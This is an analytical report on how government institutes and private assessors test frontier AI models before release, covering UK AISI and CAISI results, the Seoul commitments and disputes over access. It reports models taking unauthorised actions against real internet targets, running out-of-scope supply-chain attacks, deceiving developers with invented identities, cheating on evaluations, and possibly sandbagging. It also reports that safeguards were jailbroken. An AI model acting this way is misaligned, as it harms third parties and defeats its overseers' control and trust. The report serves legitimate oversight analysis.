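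The o1 results depend partly on how the testers counted. US AISI gave the model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and reported both the share of challenges solved at least once and the average success rate. The first measure suits hacking because an attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked and try again. By that measure, o1 did noticeably better than the older models on the public challenges but worse than the best of them on UK AISI's easiest tasks. Its trouble with tools may partly explain this. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but said a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many tests.

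Scores alone are little help in judging whether a task resembles a real attack, so US AISI had specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were.

US AISI published biology results for Sonnet, while UK AISI said it was not publishing its own at that time. US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics tools, it beat both the experts and the other models on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

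US AISI tried publicly known ways of getting round Sonnet's refusals, and most worked. UK AISI also used its own methods and could routinely get past the safeguards of the version it tested. Both institutes said these results matched earlier research on other models, and that a developer might have other protections against misuse.

The institutes said the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve, because they had spent much less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, and because users would have longer to find better techniques. They also said that the testers in the Sonnet exercise had tuned their agents to work especially well with the two Sonnet models, which could distort small differences from the OpenAI models. They wanted longer tests with more resources, including tests of models already in public use.

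Even so, the reports name the datasets and exact model versions, and explain how the agents worked, in enough detail for other researchers to repeat the public parts of the tests. This is much more useful to outside readers than a line in a system card saying that a government has tested the model.

### More American testing, less to read

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not describe how the terms had changed. At least five of the twenty signatories, all US-based, now had testing agreements with the US government.

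The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as other research. Developers often give evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials could use secret knowledge of weapons or attackers' methods. The public would be unlikely to see the details of such tests.

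CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but readers cannot calculate from the announcement what share is public. NIST gave the total without listing the evaluations or separating tests done before release from those done after. The two public joint reports from 2024 make up less than 5% of the total, but the full share is higher because CAISI had also published other assessments. Some of the evaluations covered models that were still unreleased, and a delay in publishing those results is easier to justify.

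Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on 11 May. In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models for use inside the government.

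The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use, or when companies would begin using the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had nevertheless declined to hand over key documents.

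By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and had no permanent director. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this arrangement would let political officials alter or mute unwelcome findings, while others thought that a closer connection to the president might bring the institute more attention and money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

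CAISI continued some of its public work after the halt. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is not a signatory. In October, CAISI and two security agencies issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month, Scale AI, a data and testing company, published a chemistry test developed under a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 expert-written questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. None of these publications includes what CAISI found when it tested a signatory's new model.

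There are good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings in 2024. But the case for withholding is much weaker for basic facts, such as which model CAISI tested, for how long and in which areas. Paragraph VIII places the duty to explain on the company, so a signatory could publish those facts itself unless its agreement forbids it.

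### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI published more, but not a full report on every model. Some of its results appear only as trends across many models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Other posts cover particular models, such as a November 2025 post on tests for misaligned behaviour that included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

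#### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called "capture the flag" challenges, the model looks for weaknesses in a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text to prove it got in. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

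These challenges test skills separately, but a real attack combines many steps. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

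Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack such equipment. UK AISI also noted that its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but did not reach a conclusion about well-defended ones.

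UK AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The April result on Cooling Tower was already out of date, even though the model's name had not changed. If a company reports only one government test of an early version, it may be describing a weaker model than the one people eventually use.

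OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. In a set of 95 shorter tasks, it passed 71.4% of the expert-level ones, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the 73% in UK AISI's April post, which suggests that the tasks or the scoring differed. The gap of about three points between the models is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable.

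In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. In July the institute added a warning about its measurements because it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

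#### Mythos 5 and an accident during testing

Anthropic's Mythos 5 followed in June. None of the posts UK AISI had listed by 26 October has a title mentioning a pre-release evaluation of the model, though it does appear in the list because of an accident.

On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models. It found that in ten of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute catalogued 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on.

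Pre-deployment access also carries this risk, because testers handle models whose abilities they do not yet know, sometimes with the usual protections off. Companies can reasonably ask how secure an institute's systems are before giving it a model. UK AISI described changes to its security on 1 October. Its disclosure gave companies and the public more to judge it by than an assurance alone would have.

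#### GPT-6 Astra and the supply-chain simulation

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, using lessons from earlier incidents. It placed the model in a simulated internet, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers off, and gave it a security task with a defined scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside that scope in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

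The testers then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In some of these cases, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

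To complete an attack, a model must be both willing to go beyond its task and skilled enough to finish, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may partly reflect greater skill. But UK AISI also found more unauthorised activity of various kinds. Its main reservation was that GPT-6 Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have made the rate too high or too low, because a model might attack more freely if it believed nobody would suffer, or behave better if it suspected a test. The institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, where OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it.

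#### The Zero Energy network

In December UK AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company's network has three separate parts, and the designers planted no attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

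GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. UK AISI had expected the simulation to remain difficult for several months. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models got through as soon as the institute tested them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

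The testers accidentally made the task easier by misconfiguring a router, which let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though without any login details. There were no human defenders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. The result is strong evidence that these models can find their own route through a well-secured network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

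OpenAI says that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so this also counts as pre-deployment access. The public learned the results about two weeks after the release. The wait had been 28 days for the upgraded Sonnet, 13 for o1 and 25 for the GPT-6 Astra supply-chain tests. In the Zero Energy case, the institute shared its findings with the prime minister before publishing them.

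### What the system cards add

Because of these delays, anyone deciding on launch day whether to use a model usually has to rely on the developer's system card to learn about government testing. To fulfil the part of Paragraph VIII about model risks, the card would need to state which institute tested the model, which version it tested, how long it had access and which subjects the tests covered.

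Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section of about two pages headed "External testing". It is in the part of the card on autonomy, meaning what the model can do without supervision, and hacking has a separate chapter. UK AISI's April post is entirely about hacking, so the section and the post may describe different work. The heading also doesn't indicate whether the testers came from a government or a private organisation.

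OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. In the seven-point safety overview that opens the card, OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to get round the model's refusals but does not name a government institute. Later in the card, it names a private tester, Gray Swan, which helped measure the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other people's content.

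OpenAI writes in the overview that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope", but UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did.

Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave better across ordinary work and still be more dangerous in a particular situation. OpenAI relied on its own set of alignment tests and on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. UK AISI built a narrower test around a kind of failure that had already occurred, and ran it with the classifiers off. OpenAI acknowledges in the overview that its results have limits, including that the model may recognise a test.

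Some readers learned of outside findings on this point from the trade press. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's article on the release for the software security company Socket, reported that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring. But a customer who read only OpenAI's seven points would have read that the new model kept to its limits better than the old one, without being told that outside testers had seen it do the opposite.

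## What happened when an institute was not given a model in time?

In 2025 Google gave UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after the public release. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. UK AISI tests models by voluntary agreement, so it could not insist on access. British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google probably did break them by not saying who had tested the model, but the commitments did not require it to give UK AISI the model before release.

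### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, claiming that it beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company published nothing about safety tests that day. TIME reported that by early April Google had extended the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run internal tests before the release and that a model card was "forthcoming". According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the spokesperson did not address Fortune's question about whether UK AISI or its US counterpart had evaluated the model, although Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

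The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google would release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish its safety test results at the production launch. That might justify a delay for a small trial, but Google had already offered this model to all its free users.

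Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It covers safety in about two of its seven pages and mentions no testers from outside the company. It refers to evaluators "outside of the model development team", but the context suggests these were Google staff from another team.

On 28 April Google replaced this with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous capabilities and a reference to unnamed "third party external testers". In a further update on 9 May, Google said that outsiders help it test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations". Google had no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks of its own and pointed out that the outside testers covered chemistry, but it did not report what they had found.

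The same card shows why an early second opinion would have been useful. The version Google released in March had reached an alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Google sets these alerts well below its critical capability levels, so the result meant that a model might soon reach the critical level in the subject UK AISI tests most, not that this model was dangerous.

Google gave a fuller account in late June in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It said it had paid civil society and commercial organisations to test the model over several weeks. They tested a version called Preview 05-06, named after a date six weeks after the first public release, but not the final version. Google did not name the organisations or say whether any government had taken part.

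### The letter to Demis Hassabis

In early July a parliamentarian asked the UK technology secretary what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the reply from Feryal Clark, a minister in his department. She wrote that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was talking to the major developers about their safety frameworks, but she did not say whether Google had complied.

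On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They accused Google of releasing the model without the transparency that Paragraph VIII requires, and called this "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to do three things:

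- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties are testing the model, and exactly when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company described checks by UK AISI and other outside testers as part of its "development process" and said that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". More than five months after the model became public, the company told TIME that it had shared it with UK AISI only after 25 March, although the statement could easily be read to mean that the institute had tested it before release. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three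 of its other outside testers.

OpenAI and xAI were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too, and had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. Google's conduct looks fairly typical of the industry, but other companies' delays have no bearing on whether Google kept its own promise.

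### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

The accusation is that Google gave UK AISI the model late and was slow to explain who had tested it. The table lists the clauses that could apply to each complaint.

| Clause | Late access for UK AISI | Late explanation of who tested the model |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: external red-teaming and public reporting on models | No breach: the clause names no tester and sets no date | Arguable: companies promise to report capabilities and limitations, but without a deadline |
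| Paragraph I: risk assessment before deployment | Probably no breach: companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | No breach: the clause concerns assessment |
| Paragraph VII: public transparency | No breach: the clause concerns information | Arguable: the clause has no deadline and allows exceptions |
| Paragraph VIII: explaining the role of outsiders | No breach: a company may involve no outsiders | Probable breach, at least on the role of governments |

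The letter makes Paragraph I sound stricter than it is. The signatories describe a single commitment to conduct safety tests "before deploying" a model, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate. These phrases come from separate sentences in the Seoul text, and the sentence about outside results doesn't say when the company must have them. Google says it did assess risks before deployment. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful than the letter and claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph.

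UK AISI also has a weak claim under Paragraph I because Google's home government is the US government. The paragraph mentions independent third-party evaluators and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", and UK AISI could perhaps qualify as either. But Google would decide whether to use it as an evaluator, and the US government would decide whether it was an appropriate body.

The case under Paragraph VIII is much stronger. PauseAI argues that Google explicitly broke it by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Google could answer that the paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't require it to answer journalists. It could add that it committed to describing its process for assessing risks, which one document could do for several models. On that view, the June technical report was the explanation, and it explained the role of private testers reasonably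 well.

But the June report didn't mention UK AISI, so the account was incomplete unless the institute received the model after June. The lack of a deadline is also a weak defence, because a promise to explain would be worthless if a company could put it off indefinitely. Some time limit must be implied, and five months of silence about governments, after direct questions, seems longer than a reasonable limit would allow.

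Such delays were likely because Google planned to publish a detailed report once per model family, after making the models generally available. People could therefore use an experimental or preview version for months before learning how outsiders had assessed it. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warned that if Google stopped publishing separate results for versions adapted for tasks such as coding, readers might miss risks that the original model did not have.

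OpenAI avoided a similar dispute over GPT-4.1 by saying that it was not a frontier model. Google could not plausibly make the same claim about its own model, because it advertised the model as beating its competitors.

Google could easily have avoided the breach. If it had written on 25 March that no government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have met the part of Paragraph VIII that concerns governments and model risks, even though UK AISI would still have had to wait for the model. The late access is less consistent with the loose understanding on pre-deployment testing reached at Bletchley Park than with the Seoul pledge, but the signatories did not mention that understanding in their letter.

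### The White House asks to go first, September and October 2026

In September 2026, Henry de Zoete told a UK parliamentary committee that UK AISI had not had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

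De Zoete said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair point about the general trend, but it is less reassuring about Mythos 5.1, because UK AISI had found in the spring that a newer version of Mythos could complete simulated attacks that the previous version had failed to complete.

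On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to an unnamed senior official cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners.

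A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Bloomberg called the request a change of US policy, although the American official had told Politico that it was already the policy for "every new frontier model". Both descriptions could be accurate if US agencies had examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI gave it to UK AISI, but neither outlet reported that they had.

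OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, on how they had responded to the request. Politico took the handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying. The companies had to choose between shutting out one of the world's best-funded testing institutes and displeasing the White House. The reports describe a request, not an order, but both companies had good reason to take it seriously because the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year.

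The effect of a hold on pre-release testing depended on whether the model was on general sale. Once Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were on sale, UK AISI could presumably use them as any customer could. It would have lost the chance to find problems that the developer could fix before launch, and perhaps access to a version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so the institute had no public version to test.

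The British government played the dispute down. It said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, but added that AI risks "do not stop at national borders".

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed in a speech that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

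When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation. He was at least partly right, because UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It is less clear whether Anthropic has since given the institute Mythos 5.1.

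### What the Seoul text gave the British institute

The Seoul text reserves some roles for "home governments". In both cases that meant the US government, so the commitments gave UK AISI little it could cite. DeepMind's London offices did not change this, because the signatory is Google.

Paragraph VIII did apply, but the public wouldn't have learned much from it. Anthropic announced that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so attentive readers could work out that UK AISI had been left out. But the paragraph doesn't require an explanation of why a particular outsider is missing, so a signatory could comply in full without disclosing that one government had asked it to exclude another. The public learned about the request from Politico's unnamed sources.

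UK AISI's access to models depended on decisions it did not control. In 2025 Google released its model before sharing it with the institute, and no government had asked Google to do so. In 2026 the developers had an established relationship with the institute, but a request from another government could still interrupt it. Britain regained access by lobbying, because the pledge had no clause entitling the institute or the UK government to a model.

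### Should the home government test first?

The case for an American head start is strongest for hacking. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in common software may also find them in government networks, and officials would want to fix those weaknesses before more people can use the model. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Each additional tester also adds a place where something can go wrong, as UK AISI found in July when agents it was testing acted against real targets on the internet.

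The home government may also be better placed to act on what it learns. It has legal authority over the developer, and its testers can draw on secrets that it might not share even with a close ally. The Seoul text gives this view some support by singling out home governments.

The main practical objection is time. Suppose a developer has a finished model eight weeks before launch. If US agencies test it first and take six weeks, UK AISI gets two, and if they take all eight, it gets none unless the company postpones the launch. Both institutes would have the full eight weeks if they worked in parallel, as they did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. They could also compare results and catch each other's mistakes.

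Relying on CAISI, the American institute, alone would also leave the public with less information, since officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments. A home government may want its own companies to beat foreign competitors, which gives it a reason to play down bad results. A model released worldwide can harm people in countries whose governments had no part in testing it. If every government insisted on testing its own companies' models first, the UK, which has no signatory of its own, would never be the first to test a signatory's model.

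The security argument is also weaker once a model is on sale. If American agencies were still withholding Opus 5.5 from UK AISI after 22 September, the institute's professional testers lacked access to a model that ordinary customers could buy. A head start of a week or two, ending on a fixed date before the launch, would let the United States protect its own systems and still leave time for a second assessment. No such limit appears in the reports of the White House request.

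## What do private assessors and academics get to see before release?

By late 2026 a few private assessors could read a frontier model's unedited reasoning and some of its developer's internal records. When the first companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, hardly any assessor could use an unreleased model. Assessors still usually get a few weeks with the model through an API, the remote connection that customers' software also uses. The developer chooses the assessor and usually reviews what it writes. Academics without such access mostly have to wait for the public version.

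### The position at the signing

Zach Stein-Perlman searched the public record in May 2024 for his blog, AI Lab Watch. He found only one recent case of a company sharing models with outside evaluators before release. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with unnamed groups that apparently included UK AISI, a government institute. The testers got versions with safety training and could not fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples). He listed "Currently nothing" for both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had tested Claude 2 and GPT-4 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

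Several companies had used outside red-teamers in this period, but Stein-Perlman did not count them as evaluators. He said red-teamers each spend about ten hours trying whatever they like, while evaluators bring standard tests that took some 10,000 hours to build.

There were also few evaluators to choose from. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, from March 2024, described METR, which had 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluations dated between March 2023 and August 2024, then eleven in partnership with Anthropic or OpenAI by September 2026. The list doesn't separate tests done before release from those done after. METR also reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

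### What the testers get to use

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms of outside testing for one recent model from each company. The table covers the six Seoul signatories in that comparison, including Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai.

| Company and model | Longest window | Version tested | Most open access | Publication |
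|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early snapshots | API, with no detail on filters | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Early checkpoints and final candidates | Helpful-only or base model | After company review, but free for tests on the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview | Filters off | Not stated |
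| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | In the last round, the version it released | Helpful-only or base model | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Without approval, after release |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No outside testing mentioned | | | |

Many of these entries are the companies' own survey answers. xAI reports the longest window and very open access, but it names no evaluator, so nobody outside the company can confirm either claim. Z.ai's only named tester is a state body, an academy under a Chinese government ministry. OpenAI's answer is easier to check because it names nine testing groups and their subjects. Two are government institutes, one belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and the other six are private organisations.

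Testers can start sooner on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development, but the developer may then change the model. Testing the final version avoids this problem, but that version may arrive only days before the launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final version. Anthropic had outside testers summarise their first findings on Sonnet 4.5, then tried to reproduce them on checkpoints and the final version. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves the last check to the company.

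What testers can learn depends on which safeguards are on. With the normal filters on, they learn what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Testing a helpful-only model comes closer to showing what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since a thief could remove the filters and train away the refusals. Google's testers had the filters off, but the comparison doesn't mention a version without refusal training.

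Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought. This access can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it recognises a test. A tester who saw only the answers might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

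Internal documents are the hardest thing for outside assessors to get. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for a review of an Anthropic risk report. METR was reviewing the company's reasoning about risk, so API access alone would have been of little use.

### How much can testers find in two weeks?

Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a short test. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 9.5% for 100 runs and about 95% for 3,000.

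A team that can complete 150 runs a day needs 20 days to reach 3,000. In ten days it would complete 1,500 runs and have a 78% chance of seeing the behaviour. In three days it would complete 450 and have a 36% chance. After release, a million runs by customers would produce the behaviour about 1,000 times.

Finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. If testers find nothing in 100 runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. To have a 95% chance of catching something that happens once in 10,000 runs, the same team would need about 30,000 runs, or 200 days.

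Extra computing power can replace some days of testing, if the developer allows it. Google and xAI gave evaluators higher usage limits than their customers, while Z.ai said it set no limit. Long tasks are a bigger obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's median run in UK AISI's Zero Energy simulation took 42.6 hours, so a team would need to run about 266 copies at once to finish 150 runs a day.

The arithmetic also holds only if the testers chose the right situation and would recognise the behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure we learn much from a test beyond its specific settings. More time helps testers catch rare events, but they could run the wrong test 3,000 times and still find nothing.

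### Checking the developer's work or testing afresh

An outside assessor doesn't always need to run the model. In August 2025, the industry's Frontier Model Forum distinguished three functions of outside assessment: confirming the developer's work, testing the model with independent methods (which the Forum calls "robustness"), and supplying expertise the developer lacks.

An assessor might check a result by repeating the developer's test, examining its design, or following the argument from the evidence to the decision. When examining the design, a reviewer could ask whether a quiz about dangerous pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Repeating the test can catch mistakes in how staff ran it, which a design review would miss, but it will not reveal that the test measures the wrong thing.

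Independent methods can reveal that, because the assessor chooses what to ask. These methods require more hands-on access and time, and their quality varies. But two teams reaching the same conclusion by different methods is better evidence than one team checking the other's calculations.

OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. For GPT-5, OpenAI also had assessors run their own tests. It asked a panel of biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only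 model and score how much it helped.

The Forum adds that a developer's own staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the main testing team. That may be good practice, but these staff are not "external actors", so a company could not count their work as outside involvement under Paragraph VIII.

### What METR and Apollo Research could conclude

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final checkpoint, a version with fewer restrictions, the raw chain of thought and written answers about OpenAI's safety work. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it in half of its attempts. The model kept cheating, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

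METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. But it based this partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Using this evidence was reasonable, but it made the conclusion less independent than a reader might expect from an outside test.

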